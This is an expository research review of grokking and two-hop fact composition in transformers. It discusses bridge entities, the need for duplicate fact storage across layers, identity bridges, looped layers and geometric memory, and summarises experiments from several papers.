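Many networks generalise without delay. Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy rose closer together when the training set was large, and Nanda and colleagues found that the gap disappeared with enough data. Small initial weights or a small output scale can have the same effect. Yao and colleagues saw no delay on withheld anchor pairs when the initial weights were small. Exoo and colleagues' network learned to compose without a fixed set of examples to fit first.

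Models can also grok when there is nothing to compose. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed the delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples. They also induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant numbers to the input. A linear model has no sequence of operations to learn and only has to find weights that keep irrelevant inputs from affecting its predictions.

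Even in the arithmetic experiments, the delayed success is evidence that the network learned a rule, but not that it can compose operations. If we treat b as an operation applied to the key a, the test uses keys that were withheld from training for that operation. Success on these keys rules out a lookup table, but no equation applies two operations in turn. The permutation table has the same limitation, because each permutation is a single token and the network learns only how pairs of tokens combine.

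In an anchor task, a network could store its training sequences first and learn a separate mapping for each anchor pair much later. Its accuracy on new sequences with pairs seen in training would then jump after a long plateau, just as in grokking, but it would still fail on every withheld pair.

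## Why do transformers fail to combine facts they have stored?

In an anchor task, an operation such as "add 5" works on every key, so the network has to learn it only once. Facts about people follow no such rule, because nothing about one person determines their spouse's name. The network therefore has to memorise each fact separately. To answer a two-hop question, it has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another.

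*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two facts, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964". To work out when Barack's wife was born by combining these facts, a network must first find Michelle, the bridge entity, whom the question doesn't mention, and then find her birth year. If the network could write "Michelle" first, it would read her name back as an ordinary token and then need to look up only one fact. In the experiments below, it usually has to answer in a single pass through its layers.

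In anchor-task terms, Barack is the key, and "wife" and "born" are the anchors. Each relation is a table that follows no rule, like the random permutations in Ali's task. But these tables are much larger, and the network also trains on their individual entries.

### The founding experiment

Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 random relations, each leading to a random entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. Each fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, so there are about 800,000 two-hop chains.

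The training data included all 40,000 single facts, but only 38,000 of them (the exposed facts) could occur in two-hop training questions, which left 2,000 unexposed. The in-distribution (ID) test used new combinations of exposed facts, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test used chains of two unexposed facts.

This OOD test is stricter than the one in the anchor tasks because it requires facts that the network has never combined with anything. The ID test here is the closest equivalent to withholding a pair of anchors.

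The main run used 7.2 two-hop training questions for every exposed fact. An eight-layer transformer answered over 99% of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 steps, but until then its in-distribution (ID) accuracy never exceeded 9.2%. ID accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy did not improve even after 2 million steps.

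A higher ratio of two-hop questions to single facts shortened the delay. At a ratio of 18, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Training at that ratio covers about 95% of all possible chains of exposed facts, so few combinations are left to test.

Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made little difference to the delay, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence against a critical data size. But the result fits the circuit-efficiency theory behind that idea. Because the facts are random, the compositional solution also grows with the data, unlike the rule for modular addition. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything stores about 314,000 answers, while one that composes needs at most 78,000 facts, including duplicates. Doubling the number of entities doubles both figures and leaves the ratio between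 them unchanged.

### The circuit, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues used two methods to study how the network answers. The logit lens passes an internal vector through the output layer to show which token the vector most resembles. Causal tracing replaces an internal vector with one from an altered question and measures how often the answer changes.

The input has three tokens, such as "Barack", "wife" and "born". After grokking, the network processes them as follows:

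1. Up to layer 5, the network looks up Barack's wife at the position of "wife". The vector there comes to represent Michelle.
2. At the position of "born", the same layers carry the relation forward without using it yet.
3. In layers 6 to 8, the position of "born" receives the bridge entity from the position of "wife". The network looks up Michelle's birth year and outputs 1964.

When grokking began, the vector at "wife" already resembled the bridge entity, but changing it had little effect on the answer. That effect grew greatly during grokking. The network therefore seems to learn the second lookup late, and until then it mostly recalls the answers to whole questions.

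The circuit explains why a fact may have to be stored twice. Information moves only upwards through the layers. When the question is simply when Michelle was born, her name is in the input, so the lower layers can look up the year. In the two-hop question, a representation of her appears only around layer 5, above the layers that store this fact, so the upper layers need their own copy.

Training favours storing a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact serves as the second hop of some training question, which an unexposed fact never does. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 still held the right bridge entity and relation in the out-of-distribution questions. In the Michelle example, the network had identified her as the bridge entity, but its upper layers did not store her birth year.

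By the same logic, each further hop needs another copy of the facts in a higher layer. This fits the results of *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, in which Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on chains of two to four hops. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

### Estimating the number of copies

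*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested the two-copy explanation by measuring how much networks can store. Earlier work had found that a transformer can hold about 2 bits of facts per parameter. The size a network needs to master a task therefore indicates how much it had to memorise.

Their data described fictional people, each with 17 random relations to other people. For 10,000 people, the relations alone would require roughly the following (calculated from the task's definition):

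| Solution | Bits to store | Parameters needed | New questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate answer for every two-hop question | 38 million | 19 million | None |
| Two copies of each fact | 4.5 million | 2.3 million | Those whose facts both appeared at the same hop in training |
| One reusable copy of each fact | 2.3 million | 1.1 million | All those whose facts it knows |

The measured capacities and the results on seven kinds of withheld question best fit the idea that the networks stored two copies of the facts. When the networks wrote out the intermediate answer, the measurements suggested they stored only one.

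The capacity estimate is rough, because Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter in their own runs on single facts. The withheld questions are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on the assumed number of bits. Johnston and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the bridge entity from the networks' internal vectors, but the classifiers failed to find it.

### Comparing two facts is easier

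In some tasks, transformers can combine facts that they saw only individually in training. Wang and colleagues also trained a network to compare entities by attributes such as age. Each of the 1,000 entities had 20 attributes, and each attribute had one of 20 ordered values. The network learned the individual values and, for age, had to answer whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. For 10% of the individual facts, the training data included no comparisons.

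The network again generalised long after it had fitted the training data, but this time its generalisation extended to the unexposed facts. This is because the lower layers look up both ages in parallel, each at the position of its own entity, and the upper layers compare them. Both lookups start from a name in the input, so the network needs only one copy of each fact.

For each attribute, the upper layers have to handle only 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of values, which they can learn from the exposed facts. They don't need information about particular people. The difficulty therefore comes from needing the result of one lookup before starting the next, rather than from combining two stored facts in itself.

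### Which hop fails?

The OOD test in the founding experiment combined two unexposed facts, so accuracy alone couldn't show which hop failed. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the hops separately, using the same numbers of entities, relations and facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Learned after the training data are fitted |
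| Unexposed | Exposed | Learned later still |
| Exposed | Unexposed | Not learned |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Not learned |

The network learns in three stages. It first memorises its training data, then combines exposed facts in new ways, and finally learns to use an unexposed fact in the first hop. It always fails when the second fact is unexposed. On three-hop questions, too, it could handle an unexposed fact only in the first hop.

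Ye and colleagues then removed some exposed facts from the second hop of all training questions but left them in the first hop. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, and its accuracy on other questions didn't change. The same happened when the network also trained on those facts individually. Facts that appeared more often in the second hop became usable there earlier.

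Ye and colleagues call this a need for "query-level" exposure. The training data must include some question that uses the second fact in its second hop, as the two-copy explanation predicts, but it doesn't have to include the test question itself.

A network trained only on two-hop questions, without the single facts, still learned to answer new combinations of exposed facts, much as networks in the anchor tasks learn operations that never appear alone in training. Adding the single facts made this happen much earlier. A position in these transformers receives no information from later tokens, so "Barack, wife" produces the same vector at "wife" whether or not "born" follows. Training on the single fact therefore shapes the vector that the two-hop question uses.

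### A readable bridge entity may be unused

Being able to read the bridge entity from an internal vector doesn't show that the network uses it. In the memorising stage, Ye and colleagues could already identify 92% of the exposed bridge entities with the logit lens, yet the network failed on nearly all new two-hop questions.

A more demanding test is to move the vector into another question. For example, the vector for Barack's wife can replace the corresponding vector in a question about the birthplace of someone else's boss. If the network then gives Michelle's birthplace, the vector represents her in a form the network can use in other questions. These transfers almost never worked in the memorising stage, but they worked once the network could generalise.

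In between, the layer 5 vectors for questions with the same bridge entity became more consistent. They were scattered at first, but those from exposed facts converged as accuracy on new combinations rose. Vectors from unexposed facts joined them later, as the network began to answer questions that used those facts in the first hop. This last stage occurred when 80% of the facts were exposed, but not at 50% or 30%.

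A transformer can also use a bridge entity that its output layer can't decode. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues left the exposed single facts out of training but kept the two-hop questions that depend on them. At first the network could answer questions about some of the missing facts, but it later lost this ability while its two-hop accuracy continued to rise. It had apparently moved to a representation that the output layer couldn't decode.

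### Does grokking create a new path?

If ordinary transformers fail because they need two copies of a fact at different depths, a network that uses the same weights at several depths should do better. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) lists reusing one computation in this way as a separate way to generalise beyond the combinations that training covers.

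He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether the long wait for grokking produces a better network in weight-sharing transformers of this kind. They again used 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, of which 2,000 were unexposed, with 18 two-hop training questions per exposed fact.

These networks did learn to combine two unexposed facts, in three steps:

- By about 100,000 training steps, they had fitted the training data.
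- Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity began to appear in the middle layers for questions about unexposed facts.
- They then learned to use it, and accuracy levelled off after a million steps.

In a second condition, He and colleagues added training questions that paired each unexposed fact from the test with an exposed one, once as the first hop and once as the second. They kept the test questions, which combined two originally unexposed facts, out of training. The network now succeeded within 300,000 steps, and the bridge entity appeared in the middle layers for every correct answer. The networks from the two conditions also performed alike when they later learned new facts.

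He and colleagues conclude that the network builds a reasoning path early, using exposed facts, and that grokking slowly connects the remaining facts to this path rather than creating a new way of reasoning. Prolonged training is unnecessary when the training data contains enough two-hop questions.

This is compatible with the finding of Wang and colleagues that the second lookup develops during grokking, because the two papers examine different delays. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit at a ratio of 9, while the network was still learning to combine exposed facts. At a ratio of 18, a network can combine them almost as soon as it has fitted its data, so He and colleagues studied the later delay before it can use unexposed facts. A path for exposed facts should already exist during that delay.

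Their evidence that the path is the same comes from the logit lens, which shows the same bridge entity in the same part of the network. It can't show that the entity has the same effect on the answer. The similar performance on new facts gives some independent support for the path being the same.

### Grokking without the bridge entity

In a third condition, He and colleagues added only the questions that used unexposed facts as the second hop. This produced what they call "fake" grokking, in which test accuracy again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, but the correct bridge entity no longer appeared in the middle layers.

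The network memorised new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. This is stronger evidence that it had stopped composing than the missing bridge entity, which alone wouldn't prove it because a network can use a bridge entity that the logit lens can't read. He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding questions, because each run could take more than a million steps. They don't know which kinds of data lead to fake grokking.

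In the transfer test, the trained networks received 2,000 new facts about the same entities. The new training data also contained 8,000 of the original exposed facts and all two-hop questions built from those, but no two-hop questions that used the new facts.

Networks that had learned to answer two-hop questions through a bridge entity, the entity that links the two facts, could immediately use a new fact in the first hop. When the new fact was in the second hop, they identified the correct bridge entity but failed to produce the final answer. Answering correctly required another period of grokking or many more two-hop questions about the new facts.

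The fine-tuning data may make transfer look weaker than it is. If He and colleagues picked the 8,000 old facts at random, each entity kept about four, which gives about 32,000 two-hop questions, or four per old fact, compared with 18 per fact in the original training. A test with denser two-hop data about the old facts would show whether the weak transfer comes from the network or from the fine-tuning. He and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to weight-sharing networks.

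### What single facts teach the upper layers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why training an ordinary eight-layer transformer on a single fact doesn't also store that fact in the upper layers. Even after 3.5 million steps, the models showed the same pattern of success and failure that Ye and colleagues found.

Their explanation is that the lower layers look up the facts, so the upper layers don't have to. Given "Michelle, born", the network has already found 1964 by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass the answer on in the form the output layer uses. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must instead look up the year from a vector for Michelle.

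Two measurements support this account. A linear map could predict the final vector from the layer 5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the one before it in layers 6 to 8. This lowered accuracy only slightly on single facts, but to almost zero on two-hop questions.

These measurements compare single facts with two-hop questions, so they don't directly test unexposed facts. To test these facts directly, Zhang and colleagues took vectors for entities and relations from layer 5 of the trained network and paired them to represent the unexposed facts. They fed these pairs into layer 6 and trained only layers 6 to 8 to give the right answers, alternating this with ordinary training.

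The network then needed only 7,750 extra steps to become much better at questions with an unexposed second fact, although it had still never seen a two-hop question about one. The lower layers already supplied a usable bridge entity, so the missing part was an upper-layer lookup for those facts.

The upper layers successfully look up facts that served as a second hop in training and fail only on those that never did. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the problem too broadly when they say that the upper layers map representations to outputs instead of reasoning over them.

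### Missing copy or wrong form?

For ordinary transformers trained from scratch, the best-supported explanation is that the upper layers lack a copy of the facts needed for the second hop. Removing facts from the second hop makes the network fail on exactly those facts, and teaching them to the upper layers largely repairs the failure. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with made-up biographies written in English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, they tried nine formats of extra training data, but two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for people who had never appeared in a two-hop context.

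A copy in the right layers is still not enough if the bridge entity arrives in a form that the copy can't use. The repair by Zhang and colleagues changed both things at once, since it stored the facts in the upper layers and presented them as layer 5 vectors. In another version, they fed the ordinary token embeddings of all single facts into the upper half of the network:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy with ordinary training | With embeddings fed to the upper layers |
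|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | Exposed | Over 80% | About 6% |
| Exposed | Unexposed | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Almost 0% | About 4% |

The upper layers could now look up every fact, but the network succeeded only when the first fact was exposed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra training disturbed the alignment of bridge vectors from unexposed facts.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that storing facts in the right order across layers doesn't guarantee composition. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about fictional people, training only layers 0 to 12 on whom each person married and only layers 12 to 24 on where each spouse was born. The model remained close to chance on new two-hop questions. If order were the only problem, the model should have answered about 50% correctly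 even with the facts arranged at random. One possible reason for the failure is that the upper layers learned each birthplace from the spouse's written name, which may produce a different vector from the one the first lookup supplies.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, separate the two explanations most cleanly. They ran the same four layers twice so that both hops could use one copy of each fact. On questions about entities that had never appeared in two-hop training, this network scored at most 1.2%. Accuracy was close to 100% when a modified version passed the bridge entity to the second run as its token embedding and training graded only the answers. When that version passed on the internal vector instead, accuracy fell to 3% or less, although the network had identified the right bridge entity in at least 99.9% of the questions.

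Networks can learn a suitable form of the bridge entity from data, since the weight-sharing networks of Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues worked without this modification. Those networks trained on 12.6 and 18 two-hop questions per exposed fact, respectively, compared with two in Zhang and Chen's main experiment. The form of the bridge entity may also explain why new second facts transferred poorly in the experiment by He and colleagues, even though shared weights should have made another copy of those facts unnecessary.

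When a pretrained model learns a new first fact but fails to combine it with a stored second fact, the main problem seems to be the form in which it represents the bridge entity, which links the two facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts such as a person's new citizenship, then asked for that country's head of state. The models could state the new country but often named the old country's head of state. In a Qwen model, replacing the internal vector for "her country" with the model's own vector for the new country raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, slightly above its 51% accuracy on its original facts. The model could already retrieve the second fact, but fine-tuning hadn't represented the new country in the form needed to retrieve it.

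## What makes stored facts combinable?

An ordinary transformer can fail a two-hop question because its upper layers hold no copy of the second fact, or because the bridge entity reaches them in a form that they can't use. Researchers have tried remedies that address different parts of this problem:

| Remedy | Change | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity bridges | Add training examples in which an item leads to itself | The network represents an item differently as an answer and as an input |
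| Looped layers | Run the same layers twice | Each hop needs its own copy of the facts |
| More questions | Train on more of the possible chains | The network sees too few combinations of relations |
| Written steps | Let the model write the bridge entity | Both the missing copy and the unusable form |

### Identity bridges

The fact "Barack's wife is Michelle" trains a network to produce "Michelle" as an output, and "Michelle is born in 1964" trains it to use "Michelle" as an input. Neither fact requires the network to treat the output and the input as the same entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) therefore added an example of the form "Michelle → Michelle" for every bridge entity, meaning an entity that links two facts. Their training data otherwise contained only single facts, so the network had never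 seen a two-hop question before the test.

They first confirmed the mismatch in a GPT-2 model trained without these examples. To use the example, they replaced "Michelle" in "Michelle, born" with the internal vector for "Barack, wife", and the model could not find the answer. The model used the same embedding table for inputs and outputs, so sharing that table is not enough to make the two Michelles equivalent.

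To explain why the extra examples help, Lin and colleagues used a model without attention weights or nonlinear functions. Each token gives a fixed score to every possible answer, and the model adds up the scores of the tokens in the question. The following scores come from a construction in their proof, leaving out terms that vanish when there are many entities:

| Token | Michelle | 1964 | Other spouses | Other years |
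|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Michelle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wife | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| born | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

These scores fit all three kinds of training example. "Barack, wife" gives 1.5 points to Michelle, "Michelle, born" gives 2 points to 1964, and "Michelle" alone gives 2 points to Michelle, each time at least 1 point more than any other answer gets. The two-hop question "Barack, wife, born" gives 1 point to 1964 and no more than 0.5 to any other answer.

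The two-hop answer depends on the 0.5 that links Barack directly to 1964, although no training example requires this link. It arises because gradient descent in such a model favours tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This norm is small when the rows of a table are multiples of a few shared patterns. In the two-by-two table of Barack's and Michelle's scores for "Michelle" and "1964", the norm would be 2.83 if Barack's score for 1964 were 0. With a score of 0.5, Barack's row is exactly half of Michelle's, and the norm falls to 2.5.

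Without the identity example, the training data no longer require a high score from Michelle to herself, and the link from Barack to 1964 stays too weak. The scores of "wife" and "born" then cancel out, so the model answers "Michelle". Lin and colleagues proved both results for one relation per hop. The proofs concern the table with the smallest norm and don't show that training always reaches it.

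With one relation per hop, the additive model, GPT-2 and three more recent transformer designs all answered nearly every two-hop question correctly after training with identity bridges. When the experimenters kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy was close to the fraction kept. The network therefore needs an identity example for each bridge entity and does not generalise from some of them to the rule that every item equals itself.

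Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine. This is expected in the additive model, where a relation adds the same scores whoever the question is about. If Barack has direct links to nine possible answers, the relation can't reliably pick out the right one. GPT-2's accuracy fell similarly, and with one relation per hop its scores had a similar structure. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 also relies on a shortcut from the first item to the answer, without looking up two facts in turn.

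Small initial weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. In these networks, the internal vector for a question such as "Barack, wife" moved close to the one for "Michelle", and accuracy rose as the two aligned. This alignment would allow a real second lookup, but it doesn't by itself prove that one takes place. In the additive model, identity bridges did not produce three-hop answers unless the training data also included two-hop questions.

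### Identity as a kind of analogy

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) explains identity bridges through analogy. Suppose a network learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. Learning the same answer for both items makes their internal vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the network may also classify a chair as furniture. "Barack, wife" and the identity example also share an answer, "Michelle", so the vectors for Barack and Michelle align, and what the network learns about her birth year carries over to him.

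The proof covers a network with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. It assumes that all token embeddings start at right angles to one another, that the network is very wide and that its initial weights are small. It also assumes that the attention layer trains before the linear layer and that second-hop facts appear less often than the other examples. Under these conditions, the network answers every test question correctly with identity bridges and performs at chance without them.

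Experiments in which all the weights trained together gave similar results:

| Network | Identity bridges | Similarity of the two vectors | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.02 | 0% |
| One layer | Yes | 0.91 | 100% |
| One layer | No | 0.01 | 1.7% |

However, the test questions leave out the first relation. The correct answer to "Barack, born" is counted as 1964, which in ordinary language would mean that Barack was born in the same year as his wife. The theorem and experiments therefore explain how a fact can spread from one item to another, but not how a network could distinguish Barack's own birth year from his wife's.

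The order of training also matters. In the analogy task, GPT-2 scored 100% when the last fact it learned was that a sofa is furniture, but only 0.7% when the last fact was that a sofa is used for resting. The second case corresponds to learning "Michelle → Michelle" last, so identity examples may not help if the network learns them after the facts.

The paper's proof that identity bridges are necessary applies only to its own setting, where training includes no two-hop questions. Wang and colleagues trained their networks on two-hop questions, and the networks learned from these to combine exposed facts without any identity examples.

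### Running the same layers twice

Looped transformers, which run the same layers twice, seem to need many two-hop questions per fact before they can combine unexposed facts. Zhang and Chen's plain version still failed when they doubled the number of questions from two per fact to four, even when they graded only the answers during training. They cite another experiment in which a looped network succeeded with about 6.8 questions per fact. The experiments also differ in other ways, so these figures don't show how many questions are needed.

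Their modified network, Baton, passes the bridge entity on as a token embedding. It succeeds with two per fact, but only if the second pass has no access to the first pass's prediction of the final answer. They also tested an earlier design, DiscoLoop, which feeds the prediction at every position back into the network. In their runs, DiscoLoop memorised the answers to the two-hop training questions in the first pass, copied them in the second, and failed on unexposed facts. When they blocked the feedback at the answer position, two runs reached 97% and 100%. DiscoLoop's developers had reported near-perfect accuracy without this change, and the cause of the discrepancy is unknown.

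Grading only the answer differs from how language models train, because they have to predict every token. After "Barack's wife's", for example, the next word could be "birthplace", "employer" or any other relation Michelle has. One version of Baton fell from near-perfect accuracy to zero when every token was graded, because the position that should compute "Michelle" had to predict the next relation instead.

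The most robust version computes the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no prediction target of its own. Zhang and Chen trained it with different targets for the words before the answer:

| Target where the next word is uncertain | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, since training grades only the answer | 99% | 99% |
| The word that actually follows | 78% | 49% |
| Frequencies of the possible words in the training data | 93% | 73% |
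| Frequencies that treat all entities alike | 93% | 58% |

These are averages over six runs, on questions about entities that never appeared in two-hop training. The methods in the last two rows change the target at only three places in a sentence. Both remove the randomness in which word comes next, and the last also removes accidental patterns in which questions the training data include. Accuracy still declined, so neither the randomness nor these patterns can fully explain the decline. These changes are useful for diagnosis but impractical for training, because they require exact knowledge of how the data were generated.

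During the decline, the network still answered every single-fact question about these entities, so it had not forgotten the facts. In 17 of 18 runs, it also found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Supplying the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The second lookup had deteriorated even though the same layers could still retrieve the fact for a single-fact question, and Zhang and Chen do not know why.

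### How many questions longer chains need

Yao and colleagues measured how many training questions a GPT-2 model needs to learn chains of two to four hops. They arranged the entities in five levels, with each fact linking an entity to one in the next level, and trained the model on all the single facts. Their smaller dataset had 250 entities and 10 relations, and the larger had 500 entities and 20 relations.

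| Hops | Questions, small dataset | Share of all possible | Questions, large dataset | Share of all possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

For three and four hops, the table gives the smallest amount of training data tested that produced at least 80% accuracy. For two hops, it gives the amount used, because Yao and colleagues did not look for a minimum. Each extra hop multiplied the amount by four or five with ten relations, and by ten with 20 relations. The number of possible questions grows faster, by a factor of ten or 20 per hop respectively, so a growing share of them can be left out of training.

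Yao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of combinations of relations, not the number of facts in a chain. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples instead of two million. But under this restriction, the first two hops lead each starting person to one fixed person, so the model could store that connection as a single fact, which effectively shortens the chain.

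On the large dataset, a curriculum that began with two-hop questions and gradually added longer ones reduced the number of questions needed to 40,000 for three hops or 100,000 for four, not counting the shorter questions. Mixing the same questions from the start helped only a little, and four hops still required two million. Yao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps, so the mixture might have done as well with more training. In the permutation task of Wang, Nichani and colleagues, a mixture was enough.

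The test questions were sampled at random from those left out of training, so the facts in them had almost certainly appeared in training questions. The results therefore show how much data a model needs to combine facts that it has been trained to combine in other questions, but not that more training questions help with a fact that never appears in the second hop.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes "Michelle" before answering reads her name back as an ordinary token, so it needs neither a second copy of the facts nor a special form of the bridge entity. Training on written steps also gives feedback on each lookup, so the model doesn't have to learn a whole chain from the final answer alone. The model must still choose which steps to write. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers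 on fragments of longer chains, such as A = 100, B = 101, where B is always A + 1. When asked for a whole chain, the models calculated the values correctly but almost never put the items in the right order. Their accuracy improved greatly when the prompt included one worked example showing the order. The fragments had to be at least about 30% as long as the full chain.

### Facts that form a map

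All these remedies treat stored facts as separate entries that the network must retrieve and connect. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) presents evidence that a network can also store facts as a map, where an item's position reflects its relation to items it never appeared with.

The experiments use a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. Transformers learned every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to name the first node when given the last. They then had to do the same for the remaining paths. Following the links backwards would take up to ten lookups, and the transformers received no feedback on the intermediate nodes during training. They still reached high accuracy, sometimes 100%, on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes.

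The paper contrasts two ways to store a link between nodes u and v. If Φ(u) is the embedding of u, the score for v as its neighbour can be

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v) or Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v).

In the first case, called associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and the matrix W stores the links. In the second, called geometric memory, the embeddings store the links, so linked nodes have similar vectors. These similarities chain together, so all the nodes on a path end up with similar vectors. The network can then find the first node of a path in one step, by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the last node's.

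Measurements of the embeddings support this account. The first and last nodes of a path had more similar vectors than nodes from different paths, even on paths left out of the path-finding examples. The pattern also appeared in networks trained only on single links. After further training on some paths, these networks could find the first node of other paths. Networks with frozen random embeddings, which can't form a map, failed to learn the task.

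The paper does not fully explain why the map forms. On small graphs, wide networks could store the links in a lookup table after two training steps, while the map took about 100 steps to form. The map also saves little space, since a lookup table for such a sparse graph is at most twice as large.

Simpler networks suggest a partial explanation. In a network with only an embedding layer and an output layer, training favours the strongest directions of the graph's adjacency matrix, which records the links between nodes. These directions also dominate when several links are chained. If one direction is twice as strong as another, it becomes 2⁶ = 64 times as strong over six links. A network that keeps mainly these directions therefore preserves information about distant nodes.

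Geometric memory could also partly explain why identity bridges help. In a geometric memory, every item is most similar to itself, which produces errors if the data never link an item to itself. Some networks compensate by placing neighbours far from each other and nodes two links apart close together. Linking each node to itself usually removed this zigzag pattern.

A map of this kind would probably be less useful for the random facts in the two-hop experiments. In the data of Wang, Yue and colleagues, each of 2,000 entities has 20 facts, so two hops lead to up to 400 entities and three hops to nearly all of them. Closeness on the map would therefore do little to identify the answer to a particular question. The path experiments used only one kind of link and paths that never crossed, and the paper reporting them leaves open whether its findings extend to natural language.

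### Storing and composing

Geometric memory makes storing and composing harder to distinguish. In the anchor tasks, a rule takes far less space than a table of answers, but a map of these paths takes about as much space as a list of their links. A network that memorises the links can also learn relations between distant nodes that appear in no training example. It then answers a new question without following the links one by one, because training has already encoded the connection in the embeddings.

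Both the additive model's direct link from Barack to 1964 and anchor embeddings in numerical order let a network answer withheld questions without applying one operation after another. Replacing the bridge entity inside the network can help distinguish such shortcuts from two successive lookups. When Zhang and Chen did this in the two DiscoLoop runs that generalised, the answer changed to match the new bridge entity in 94% of questions in one run and 99% in the other. In the runs that copied their first answer, at most 1% of answers changed this way.

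## Do the findings hold for larger models and natural text?

Researchers have repeated some of the anchor-task comparisons on artificial commands, written sums, code and encyclopedia text. Small initial weights and strong weight decay usually still help. But the closer the data are to ordinary text, the weaker the evidence that the improvement comes from compositional reasoning.

### Commands, sentences and sums

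SCAN, the benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", is closest to the anchor tasks. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024, "turn left" occurs only on its own during training, while other commands also occur in combinations. The test uses combinations that include "turn left". Networks with small initial weights and strong decay did better than networks with large initial weights and weak decay at every amount of training data they tried.

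The "jump" version is harder, and none of Ali's networks translated a whole test command in it correctly. Networks can learn to combine left turns with other actions from commands such as "walk left", which translates into a left turn followed by a step. They can't learn to combine jumps with other actions this way, because only commands containing the word "jump" translate into jumps.

In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. One test puts different words into sentence patterns from training. The other uses new patterns, drawn equally from 21 predefined kinds. With 20,000 training examples, both groups of networks scored over 99% on familiar patterns, but those with small initial weights and strong weight decay did clearly better on new ones. In the anchor task, phases 2 and 3 likewise both had high accuracy on familiar pairs but differed on new ones.

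The addition test uses sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. Training leaves out every sum in which both numbers lie between 400 and 600, about 4% of the total. Each of these numbers still appears in training, paired with numbers outside that range, but a network can't answer the missing sums by imitating very similar ones. For example, the training sum nearest to 500 + 500 differs from it by 101 in one of the numbers.

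If the network reads the numbers digit by digit, it also never sees two hundreds digits that are each 4 or 5. It then has to apply what it learned about 4 + 5 in the other columns to the hundreds column. A two-layer network and GPT-2 both generally succeeded on the missing block when trained with small initial weights or strong weight decay, but did not generalise perfectly with the opposite settings.

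### Two settings changed together

The SCAN and COGS comparisons changed the initial weights and the weight decay together, so we can't tell which of the two helped. The same is true of the comparison on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, where one group of networks had γ = 0.5 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, and the other had γ = 0.7 and a coefficient of 0.1. At GPT-2's smallest standard width, 768, the second group's initial weights would be about 3.8 times smaller than the first's. Training networks with the two missing combinations of γ and weight decay would separate the effects.

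GPT-2's usual initial standard deviation is 0.02, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.59 at this width. The baseline networks, with γ = 0.5, therefore start with larger weights than an ordinary GPT-2, so outperforming them doesn't prove an improvement on standard practice.

Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of one setting. In the addition test, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model from its published pretrained weights. Because the starting weights were fixed, the advantage of strong weight decay there can't come from the initialisation.

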